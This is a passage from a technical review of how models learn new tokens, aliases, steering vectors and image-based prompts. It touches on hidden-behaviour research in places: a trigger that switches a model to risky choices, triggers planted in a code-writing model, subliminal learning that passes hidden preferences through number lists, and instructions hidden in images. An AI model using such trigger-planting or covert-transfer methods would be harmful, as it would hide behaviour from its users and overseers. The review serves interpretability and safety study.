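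A newer model did better on part of the problem. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then tested whether it could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. After one or more German replies in the conversation, the model called itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when there were no replies to go on. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, one that always gave the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions and one that used words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

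Descriptions can also make later demonstrations more effective. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. The version already trained on the descriptions began 50 percent of its words with vowels after four rounds, while a version without that training needed seven. So the description helped somewhat even for a chatbot that the model could not identify from its replies.

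### Random aliases and "define" tags

Real training text contains both true and false statements, so a model that acts on definitions needs some way to tell which to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replacing the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings. A training question might read "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". A separate document defined the alias, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a define tag, another random string that initially has no meaning.

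The researchers used two tags and trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and questions together for 20 passes through the data. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag always named the wrong person. As a baseline, some aliases had questions but no definition. The researchers held back one of the six questions about each person for testing.

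The second stage contained only definitions, with new people and new aliases. Both tags appeared again, but now the definitions with either tag were correct, so any difference between the tags had to come from the first stage. The measure was exact match, the share of test questions on which the model's answer matches an accepted one.

| Stage | Tag | Definition names | Questions in training | Exact match on test questions |
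|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reliable | the right person | yes | higher than with no definition |
| 1 | unreliable | the wrong person | yes | slightly lower than with no definition |
| 2 | reliable | the right person | no | higher than with the unreliable tag |
| 2 | unreliable | the right person | no | lower than with the reliable tag |

The difference in the second stage was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with its own random strings. The training loss was almost identical for the two kinds of definition, so the model had memorised them equally well, but they differed in how much they affected its answers to questions.

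One interpretation is that the reliable tag has become an alias for "the following is true". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this helpful but do not regard it as an explanation, and one of their results fits it badly. When they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the two tags grew, but definitions with a third tag, new to the model, worked better than those with the reliable tag. They cannot explain this. In runs that merged the two stages, definitions with the reliable tag worked better than those with the new one.

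The advantage of the reliable tag appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and performance was very poor when the alias came after the name. This agrees with the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A definition should therefore probably put the phrase before its meaning.

### Why learning a definition can change an answer

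Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the answer lies in the gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights. A small step of size η on a definition *d* changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{d}$. To a first approximation, the loss on a related question *q* then changes by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{q} \approx -\eta\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{q}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{d}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are perpendicular, the model memorises the definition and its answers stay the same.

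After the first stage, the researchers measured these gradients on definitions the model had not yet trained on. The gradients of definitions and related questions were more closely aligned for the reliable tag. Training on larger batches of text, which should weaken gradient descent's tendency to align gradients, also reduced the reliable tag's advantage. But larger batches lowered accuracy on everything, so this second result is hard to interpret.

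It is unlikely that the model stores the tag with the alias and checks it when answering, at least for definitions in the standard order. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations during test questions, and it could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, or even whether the alias had a definition. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

Activations do carry other traces of how a model learned an alias. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of aliases, one after another. A probe could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including aliases that were not in the probe's training data. For aliases made of ordinary words, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy was about 80 percent. After 30 more passes through all six sets shuffled together,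 the two accuracies were still about 63 and 60 percent respectively, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two phrases with equally good definitions can thus produce different activations merely because the model learned one later.

### A single direction in the weights

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that fine-tuning often amounts to adding one steering vector to the model's activations, even though it adjusts millions of weights and could in principle produce a different change for every prompt.

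They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 LoRA adapters on the feed-forward parts of its layers. All their tasks used demonstrations. In one, the model learned to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, in dilemmas that did not label the options as risky or safe. In another, it learned distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities. In a third, it learned to predict the outputs of a numerical function identified only by a random codename. They then tested whether the model could do something the examples had not shown, such as describe its own attitude to risk, name the city or state the function.

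An adapter in one well-chosen layer did at least as well as adapters in every layer. The best layer was 22 for risk, 15 for the city of Tokyo and 2 for the function 3*x* + 2. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector that each of these adapters added at 40 token positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For each adapter, they compared all 780 pairs of vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Almost all the absolute values were close to 1.

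They also trained steering vectors without an adapter, which matched or beat the adapters on all three tasks. They argue that the model already represents a concept such as riskiness and uses this representation in many later computations. Training finds a vector that pushes the activations towards the concept, so the model's choices and its description of itself change together. In support of this, the vector that the safe-choice adapter added at layer 22 was closest to output tokens such as "cautious" and "lowering", although "clarinet" was also in the top ten.

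Many different vectors can have the same effect, as with the text-reproducing vectors of Tarasov and colleagues. For cities and functions, an obvious candidate is the average activation for "London" minus the activation for "City 12345". Adding this difference in early layers also works, but the trained vectors hardly resembled it, and training again from a different random start gave another vector.

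A little algebra shows what the cosine test can establish. A LoRA adapter with narrow matrices *A* and *B* turns an input *u* into *BAu*. If all its outputs lie along one line, then

$$BAu \approx (a \cdot u)\,b$$

where *b* is a fixed direction and the number *a·u* sets how much of it the adapter adds. The adapter acts as a constant steering vector only if *a·u* is about the same for every input. If *a·u* is large when a certain phrase is present and near zero otherwise, the adapter has learned a condition. Cosine similarity ignores length, and Wang and colleagues also dropped the sign, so their comparison is compatible with both cases.

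The directly trained vectors are better evidence because they do not vary with the input. But in the city and function tasks, the researchers added the vector only at the codename's tokens. Because they chose where to apply the vector themselves, these two tasks do not explain how the weights come to recognise a phrase.

### How a constant vector can produce a conditional behaviour

In Wang and colleagues' fourth task, the model had to choose risky options when the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They trained a single vector and added it at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. On new prompts of the same kind, the model still chose correctly almost every time.

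Their explanation depends on how attention heads decide where to copy information from. At the last position, a head multiplies the residual stream *h* by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector. It compares the query with a key vector $k_j$ at every position *j* and copies most from the positions with the highest scores. Leaving out rescaling and the treatment of word order, adding a vector *v* to *h* changes each score like this:

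$$(W_Q h)\cdot k_j \;\longrightarrow\; (W_Q h)\cdot k_j + (W_Q v)\cdot k_j$$

The vector $W_Q v$ is the same in every prompt, but the keys depend on the words. If $W_Q v$ points in the direction of the trigger's key, it raises the attention score at the trigger's position. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches and little changes.

In an invented example, an attention head gives 20 positions equal scores, so each receives 5 percent of its attention. If the added vector raises the trigger's score by 4, the trigger's share rises to about 74 percent. The head then copies mostly from the trigger, and if the copied information steers the model towards risk, the model makes the risky choice. The added vector is constant, so this effect depends on whether the prompt contains the trigger.

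Wang and colleagues offer preliminary evidence from activation patching. When they overwrote the query vectors at the last token in all layers with those from the model without the added vector, the trigger stopped working, as the explanation predicts.

A later experiment on a different behaviour gives stronger support. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how often Llama-3.1-8B adopts an answer suggested by a cue in the prompt. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between a fine-tuned version and the base model, using only prompts with no cue, then added this fixed vector to the base model. On a separate set of 120 items, the rate of adopting the suggested answer rose from 0.18 to 0.87 or 0.88, depending on the layer, while a random vector left it at 0.17 or 0.18.

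A vector from prompts without cues can hardly contain information about any particular cue, so it is more likely that the base model already had a mechanism for following cues and the vector strengthened it. Placing eight turns of generic dialogue before the prompt also shifts the base model's activations, and adding that shift as a vector raised caving to 0.53 or 0.62 without fine-tuning. An arbitrary phrase is harder to explain this way, because a model has no existing response to "blue kettle" that a vector could strengthen.

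### Where the constant-vector account may fail

The trigger task shows that a constant vector *can* implement a condition, but not that ordinary fine-tuning does it this way, because Wang and colleagues left the task out of their cosine comparison. The out-of-context part of the task, in which the models were supposed to report that they had a trigger, failed. Both the adapters and the vectors did worse at this than the original model.

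The method may also favour simple solutions, because most of the evidence comes from adapters in a single layer, which have little capacity to learn anything complicated. Adapters in all layers almost completely failed the city and function tests, probably because they overfitted the training examples. The account therefore describes models that generalise well, and a model that has only memorised its examples may work differently.

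*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering with a constant vector works poorly when the change it has to imitate points in different directions for different examples, since no single vector can match them all. "Answer in one sentence" may well need a similar change for every question, but "reply in the language of the country mentioned" seems to need either a different change for each country or a vector that switches on a mechanism the model already has.

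*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) argues more formally that fine-tuning and steering can each produce changes that the other can't. Part of a layer adds *F*(*x*) to the residual stream *x*. Fine-tuning can alter *F* but must leave *x* unchanged, while steering after the addition shifts the whole sum. In the experiments, training both together gave better results than either could reach alone, which would not happen if fine-tuning were only a roundabout way of adding a vector.

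It is also uncertain how far the account extends beyond LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies models trained on the outputs of another model that had a steering vector added. With LoRA, the change in the trained models' activations soon had a similarity of more than 0.5 to the original vector. When all weights were trainable, the similarity was still above 0.3 for every trait, though the models took on the traits less strongly. But a steering vector had shaped this training data, so there was a vector to recover, which may not be true of ordinary examples that pair a phrase with a behaviour.

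Wang and colleagues did not test training on definitions, and it remains an open question whether a description of Pangolin also ends up in the weights as a direction for speaking German.

### How specific is the binding?

A useful alias works when its phrase is present and does nothing otherwise. Further training can loosen this tie, as another experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. The prompt asked for a film review from Pangolin, and the reward was

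$$R(y) = \text{sentiment}(y) + 10 \cdot \text{German}(y)$$

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 and the last term is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. After 500 steps, the model wrote in German 88 percent of the time. A model without Pangolin's description never discovered the larger reward. But the first model then tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots. Nothing in the training had rewarded it for keeping to English elsewhere, which is the job of the examples without the phrase in training by demonstration.

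The kind of trigger also seems to matter. A small preprint from July 2026 compares plain-English comments with changes to code structure as triggers planted in a code-writing model with only 350 million parameters. The comments produced their own trained output 89.3 percent of the time and an output assigned to another trigger 0.33 percent of the time, a ratio of 268. For the structural changes, the rates were 29.2 and 23.4 percent, a ratio of 1.25. The model had apparently learned to tell the comments apart, but to recognize the structural triggers as little more than unusual code.

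The figure of 1.25 is somewhat too low because some structural triggers shared an output, so the calculation counted correct responses as confusion. For one trigger, leaving out the shared case gives a ratio of about 1.6, which is still very poor. The model depended heavily on the exact wording of the comments, although the preprint calls them "semantic" triggers. In models trained on one comment each, the comment produced its output 88.5 to 95 percent of the time, but a paraphrase did so only 14.5 to 22 percent of the time.

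## Can an image carry an instruction?

A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, turns each picture into a series of input vectors, the same form a soft prompt takes. The simplest way to put an instruction in a picture is to write it out as text, and current models usually follow it. Such writing is not a learned alias, since anyone can read it. Researchers have also trained input vectors on pictures that contain no writing. Most of these vectors stand for an object, such as a particular cat, and only a few stand for something to do.

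### From pixels to input vectors

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, describe the steps for LLaVA 1.5, a popular open model. Software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. An image encoder, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, turns each patch into a vector *v*. A small network called the adapter, *A*, then maps each *v* to a vector as long as a word embedding. The language model receives these vectors followed by the embeddings *e* of the user's text:

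$$X = [A(v_1), \dots, A(v_{576}),\; e_1, \dots, e_M]$$

The language model needs no retraining to use such vectors. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only an adapter for each of three text-only language models, using captioned pictures. A judge model gave the captions these models wrote an average score of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for a standard vision-language model.

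Neo and colleagues call the picture's vectors soft prompts because they don't correspond to any token in the vocabulary. The encoder and adapter compute these vectors from the pixels, whereas the soft prompts in the earlier experiments were tuned one by one. Computing them from pixels limits which vectors a picture can produce.

Information about an object stays near the object's place in the picture. Neo and colleagues chose simple pictures with one small target object and replaced about 33 of the 576 vectors, those for the object and its immediate surroundings, with an average vector. After this change, 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned the object no longer did.

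A single image vector is harder to interpret. When Krojer and colleagues compared each vector with the most similar word embeddings, a judge model rated a match as sensible for 32 percent of them, averaged over 15 models and several layers. The figure rose to 68 percent when they instead compared the vectors with residual-stream vectors for words in full sentences. Even at the input, the image vectors were most similar to word vectors from the middle layers, so a picture seems to enter the model in a form that text reaches only after some processing.

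### Instructions written on a picture

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to reply in French and to reply in German. The models almost always followed an instruction given alone, whether it was typed or written on a picture. The researchers also gave each model 420 queries in which one instruction was typed and the conflicting one was written on a picture. Every model followed the typed instruction more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the one in the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

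The models could read both instructions, so the difference is in how readily they act on each form. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to carry out requests. Nearly all the requests at this stage are text, while pictures are material to describe. In support of this, the preference for text was largely absent before instruction tuning, and fine-tuning on harmless instructions in pictures weakened it.

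An image can in principle carry an instruction. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) describes models trained from scratch with pictures as their only input and output. The models learned to read questions and write their reasoning and answers on the picture itself. Earlier work reviewed by Zhang and colleagues also showed that altered images can carry hidden instructions.

### A new word for an object

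Textual inversion is the best-known way to learn a word from pictures. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues introduced it in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022). They wanted an image generator to draw a particular object, such as the user's own cat, given three to five photographs of it. They added a made-up word, *S\**, to the generator's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding.

The generator was a diffusion model. During its original training, it received pictures with added noise, along with their captions, and learned to predict the noise. To draw, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Textual inversion reuses this training task with the whole generator frozen:

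$$v^{*} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y))\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed version of one of the photographs after *t* steps of added noise, ε is the noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction of it. The prompt *y* is a neutral phrase such as "A photo of *S\**", and the text encoder *c* uses *v* as the embedding of *S\**. Training starts from the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat", and takes 5,000 steps.

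The new word then works in sentences that did not appear in training, such as "an oil painting of a *S\** hanging on the wall". The generator also reproduced details such as the colour pattern of a teapot better from the new word than from captions written by people asked to describe the object for an artist. This is word-like use in the sense given earlier, but the word is a noun, and the rest of the sentence supplies the instruction.

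Researchers have since taught vision-language models new words for objects in a similar way. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes two methods from 2024, MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA, that train a token for a user's own object while the model stays frozen. Later methods often use several tokens for each object. *MC-LLaVA* (2025) groups the vectors of the picture patches that show the object and uses the centre of each group as the first value of a new token, which speeds up training. *Ego* (2026) represents the object by a small selection of the picture's own vectors, so vectors taken from a picture can replace a name or a description.

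Other work aims to make the tokens more flexible. *UniCTokens* (2025) trains one set of tokens for both answering questions and drawing, so that a user can ask for "*bo* wearing its hat" without describing the hat. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) restricts a new token's embedding to combinations of the embeddings of relevant English words, which helps it combine with ordinary language. *Gate-and-Merge* (2026) gives each object its own LoRA adapter as well as a token, so the weights hold part of what the model learns about the object.

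### Learning an instruction from two pictures

Although one picture can show a model what to draw, showing it an edit takes two, one from before the edit and one from after. *Visual Instruction Inversion* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2023) learns an instruction from such a pair, for example a photograph and a drawing made from it. The method uses a frozen copy of InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to typed instructions. It trains the vectors *c* that normally encode the instruction until the model turns the first picture, *x*, into the second, *y*.

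Reconstructing *y* is not enough, because *c* could simply learn to describe the finished picture. Suppose the pair shows a wolf and then a dog in the same pose. A vector that means "this dog" would reproduce the second picture, but it wouldn't tell the model how to edit a photograph of another wolf. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = 4\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{y,t}, t, c, z_x)\|_2 + 0.1\,\big(1 - \cos(c, \Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = E(y) - E(x)$$

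The first term measures how well the model reconstructs *y* from *x* and *c*. In the second term, *E* is an image encoder whose vectors can be compared with text vectors, so Δ represents the difference between the two pictures, and training moves *c* towards Δ.

The learned instruction carried over to new pictures, and users could add typed words to it. On automatic measures of similarity, the results were comparable to those of editors given a typed instruction. A pair of examples can be more exact than words, since "Turn it into a drawing" does not specify a style. But *LoRA of Change* (2024) criticises the method because it needs a slow training run for every example and because vectors at the text input can express only a limited range of edits.

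Choosing a starting point for training is also harder for an instruction than for an object. *InstructBrush* (2024) notes that a word such as "dog" is a useful start for an object, while an edit needs a whole sentence. It therefore finds phrases that fit the pictures after the edit but not those before it, and builds the initial instruction from them.

Textual inversion and instruction inversion both use pictures only as training data, and the vectors they learn take the place of words. With textual inversion, a token learned for a cat puts that cat into a new scene. With instruction inversion, an instruction learned from a photograph of a cat and a drawing of it should turn a photograph of a house into a drawing of that house.

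### One method, two meanings

What a vector comes to stand for also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple trained soft prompts for finding objects in unusual pictures, such as aerial photographs and X-rays. They kept Qwen3-VL-8B frozen and used ten annotated pictures to train one to three vectors placed between the picture and the typed request. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects and drawing accurate boxes around them. Over 20 datasets, the soft prompts raised it from 10.8 to 14.2, the same score as the best of six LoRA adapters.

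To see what the vectors had learned, the researchers looked for the image patches most similar to them. When the request left out the object's name, the vectors were closest to patches that showed the object, so they apparently stood in for the missing name. When the request included the name, the vectors did not match such patches. The researchers conclude that in this case the vectors act as general instructions for the task.

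The first finding has direct support, but the second rests mainly on the absence of a match. A vector that doesn't resemble the object could still be doing something much narrower than a general instruction, such as correcting the size of the boxes.

The researchers also replaced each trained vector with the most similar text token or image patch and remeasured the score on nine of the datasets.

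| Added to the prompt | Mean of nine datasets | Lacrosse | FLIR camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Trained vectors | 13.1 | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| Nearest text tokens | 9.9 | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| Nearest image patches | 5.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 |

The text tokens kept 1.0 of the 4.2 points gained by training, or about a quarter. The researchers report about a third for the six datasets where the text tokens beat the unmodified prompt, although elsewhere they write that the substitutes keep "most" of the gain. With image patches, the model produced no usable boxes on three datasets. On the five others where the score was above zero, the patches kept about 28 percent of the gain and the text tokens about 35 percent, so the two are closer than the averages suggest.

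All of these requests included the object's name, so the substitution test doesn't cover the vectors that stood in for a missing name. The test is also weak evidence that the nearest words capture what the vectors mean, and learned tokens in text models have the same problem. Training began from the embedding of a blank space, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to that starting point. An ordinary space in the same position might produce some of the remaining gain, but the comparison doesn't include one.

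The gain depends heavily on the random seed used in training. When the researchers retrained the vectors with two other seeds, the lacrosse score fell from 24.1 to 11.0 and 13.2, both below the score with no added vectors. The average gain, excluding a dental dataset on which every version scored about zero, was 4.0 points in the original runs but about 1.4 over all three seeds. Repeating only the testing hardly changed the scores, so the variation comes from training.

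### Do pictures and text produce the same task vector?

If a model represents a task the same way however the task is specified, a picture could activate the same internal state as a written instruction. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tested this with six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They specified each task by an instruction, by text examples such as "Greece : Athens", or by examples with a picture in place of the country's name. They then recorded the task vector, which is the residual stream activation at a punctuation mark near the end of the prompt, after the model has read the examples.

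To test whether the vector carries the task, researchers copied it into a run that contained only a new picture and no indication of the task. When the vector came from text examples, the model Idefics2 answered correctly 51 percent of the time. With the same text examples in its prompt and no copied vector, it was correct 18 percent of the time, and it often described the picture or repeated the examples instead of answering. It scored 43 percent with picture examples in the prompt and 1 percent with only the new picture.

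A vector from a written instruction worked about as well as one from five text examples. Luo and colleagues found that task vectors grouped by task, whether they came from text or pictures, while the vectors for the words and pictures themselves stayed in separate groups. Task vectors from Mistral, the text model on which Idefics2 is based, also transferred to Idefics2 with 52 percent accuracy, so the representation probably existed before the model was trained on pictures.

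Most of these tasks need only a one-word answer, but another test used formatting instructions, which are closer to "answer in one sentence". The prompt contained an instruction to use one format, such as capital letters or quotation marks, and the researchers tried to make the model use a different one. Copying in a vector from an instruction for the second format produced that format 59 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when that instruction was in the system prompt.

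The model can process pictures and text with different parts despite the shared vector. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three models the same question about a picture and about an equivalent text, then identified the attention heads and feed-forward neurons that mattered most. On average, only 18 percent were common to both versions. Swapping the parts that processed the question, or those that produced the answer, between versions had little effect on performance, but swapping the parts that processed the picture or text severely reduced it. The question was typed in both versions, so the experiment does not show how a model would process a question presented as a picture.

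Steering vectors provide a causal test in both directions, from text to pictures and from pictures to text. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), Zeng, Subramani and colleagues studied three models that produce both text and pictures with the same weights. They made vectors for eight concepts, such as happy versus sad, from pairs of sentences or pairs of pictures. In UniAR, one of the models, text vectors had 84 percent as much effect on pictures as picture vectors did, and picture vectors had 74 percent as much effect on text as text vectors did. The concept of left versus right hardly transferred. One vector, made from low-resolution pictures, caused a model to write shorter and less certain text, so a purely visual property can have an effect much like that of an instruction.

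Zeng and colleagues found that transfer worked best when the text and picture vectors for a concept pointed in similar directions, but close alignment is not necessary. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.24 between emotion vectors from text and from pictures in Qwen3-VL. Even so, adding the text vectors at the picture's positions had nearly the same effect as adding the picture vectors. A picture and a sentence could therefore give a model the same instruction through quite different activations.

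## Can the meaning of a learned token be read back in plain language?

The meaning of a learned token can sometimes be read back in plain language, but much depends on the standard used to judge the description. The description may sound right to someone who knows what the token is for, get the same response from a model as the token does, or state what the model computes when it processes the token. It can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, "Be brief" sounds right for a token that makes a model answer in one sentence, but a model given those words could still write three paragraphs. A word that makes no sense to us could produce the one-sentence answers. Most of the evidence is about behaviour, and very little is about what the model computes.

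### The nearest real words

The vectors in a soft prompt have the same length as word embeddings, so the simplest way to read one is to replace each vector *v* with the closest real token. If $e_w$ is the embedding of token *w*, the usual rule is

$$\text{nearest}(v) = \arg\max_{w}\; e_w \cdot v$$

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how badly this can mislead. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. They also picked 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, and trained prompts to solve a task while staying close to the embeddings of one of these texts:

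$$\mathcal{L}(p) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\|p - e(\text{text})\|^2}{L}$$

Here *p* is the soft prompt, *L* is the number of vectors in it, and γ sets how strongly training pulls them toward the text. With γ at 0.01, the tokens nearest those vectors matched the unrelated text almost word for word. On four of the five tasks, the overlap was at least 94 percent and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percent. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2 percent accuracy, although its nearest tokens read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts trained to stay near a correct description of their task did no better than those near irrelevant text.

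Khashabi and colleagues explain that each token is the nearest one for a whole region of the embedding space, so infinitely many vectors translate into the same token. The network's many layers can respond very differently to vectors within one region. Larger models lost less accuracy, which fits this explanation. On film reviews, the drop was 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2 percent in the largest.

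These prompts were extreme cases because the researchers trained them to have misleading neighbours. An ordinary soft prompt's nearest words may still contain a hint. In the object-finding experiment described earlier, the nearest words kept about a quarter of the gain from training. But a reader can't tell from the words alone whether a hint is good.

One could instead train prompts to be readable from the start. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, set two requirements. A prompt is faithful if its text captures what the vectors do, and scrutable if a person can understand the text. They measured the second by perplexity, which is low for predictable text, and added it to the training objective with a weight λ:

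$$J = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{perplexity}$$

In the main experiment, reinforcement learning chose real words as the prompt for a small GPT-2 model, so the readable text was exactly what the model received. Rewarding low perplexity cut accuracy on film reviews from 81 to 71 percent for five-token prompts, and from 78 to 69 percent for fifteen-token prompts. It hardly made the prompts more readable. "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", and the longer prompts filled up with repetitions of "Site" and "Manager", which are easy to predict.

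Patel and colleagues found that one search method, tested on small and old models, lost accuracy when it also had to produce predictable text. They call this a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, which is a broader claim than their experiments support.

### Asking the model

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma what its new tokens meant and called the answers self-verbalizations. Gemma's training had included no descriptions of the tokens, so the answers could easily have been made up. To check them, the researchers introduced plug-in evaluation, which replaces the token in the prompt with its description and measures how much of the gap between default and training behaviour the description closes.

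The researchers collected single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To get the descriptions, they asked Gemma four questions, each worded three ways. They asked for synonyms, an account of what such answers are like, the tone Gemma would use, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. They then gave Gemini-2.5-Flash these replies, along with Gemma's replies to nearly the same questions without the token, and had it condense them into one instruction.

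| Concept | Trained token | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% ("voluminous") |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% ("identical") |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% ("statement") |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% ("single") |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% ("unparalleled") |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% ("nonfunctional") |
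| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% ("tiny") |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions work nearly as well as the tokens, while first synonyms do poorly. Excluding the single-sentence token, the average for first synonyms drops to 15 percent.

How sensible a synonym sounds does not reliably predict its effect. Gemma's synonym for the long-text token was "detailed", which seems right, but requests for a "detailed" answer produced 733 words on average, slightly fewer than the default 778. "Unrivaled" seems a strange synonym for flattering, yet it raised the flattery score from 1.6 to 3.3 out of 10.

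Some of the synonyms probably describe the word that training started from. The short-text token began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". The "like" token began as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". For short text, asking for an "exact" answer closes 36 percent of the gap, only a little more than the 27 percent closed by asking for an "accurate" one, the starting word.

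The long descriptions have a different weakness, which is that they can score well while describing the wrong behaviour. The training answers for the wrong-answer token contained factual errors, but Gemini's description called for a random word or string of characters and no complete sentences. This closed 127 percent of the gap, which implies a wrongness score of about 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for the training answers. Random characters are a wrong answer, but not the kind the token was meant to produce. Plug-in evaluation with a single score can't distinguish the two behaviours, but the measure *D* from the first section would, because it compares whole distributions of responses.

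It is also unclear how much of each description comes from what Gemma wrote about itself. Every question in the questionnaire ended with a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often the word "like" appeared in the replies for that token. The 83 percent therefore measures what a strong model can work out from Gemma's self-descriptions and its behaviour together. The method also requires a token to ask about, which someone looking for an unknown trigger does not have.

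### Machine-only synonyms and entangled tokens

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an informal experiment with the one-sentence token. Among the ten synonyms that Gemma gave, along with the false Greek etymology mentioned earlier, was "lack". The researchers tried asking for "a lack answer", and the average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the word closed about 65 percent of the gap:

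$$\frac{42.9 - 15.8}{42.9 - 1.2} = \frac{27.1}{41.7} \approx 0.65$$

When asked for a tiramisu recipe with a "lack" answer, Gemma replied "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word "lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's replies, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms, because they affect models as the token does but people see no connection between the two. The phrasing of the request does not explain the effect, since asking for a "record" answer left Gemma's average at 42.8 sentences. Gemini had never received Gemma's token, so "lack" must already have had this effect on it. Gemma's answer pointed to an existing word with a similar effect. The word may also make more sense to people than the name suggests, because a "lack answer" could reasonably mean an answer with something missing.

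An unrelated word can affect a model even when nobody has trained a token for the concept. One proposed case is token entanglement, which researchers put forward to explain subliminal learning. In a typical experiment on subliminal learning, a model with a prompt telling it to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also comes to prefer owls. Token entanglement would explain this through the way a model scores possible next tokens. It multiplies its final activation *h* by an output vector $u_t$ for each token *t*. If a prompt pushes *h* a distance ε along the output vector for "owl", the score of a number *n* changes by

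$$\Delta z_n = \varepsilon\; u_n \cdot u_{\text{owl}}$$

If the two output vectors overlap, making "owl" more likely also makes that number more likely, and the same holds in reverse.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides causal evidence from purpose-built models. When the researchers replaced a token's output vector with one that did not overlap its neighbours, the hidden preference no longer leaked through the other tokens. The link is much weaker in ordinary models. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) told Llama models that they loved a particular number, then asked for their favourite animal, using 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. The overlap of the output vectors correlated with the animal's score at 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Two small Qwen models, which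 split numbers into digits, showed no positive correlation.

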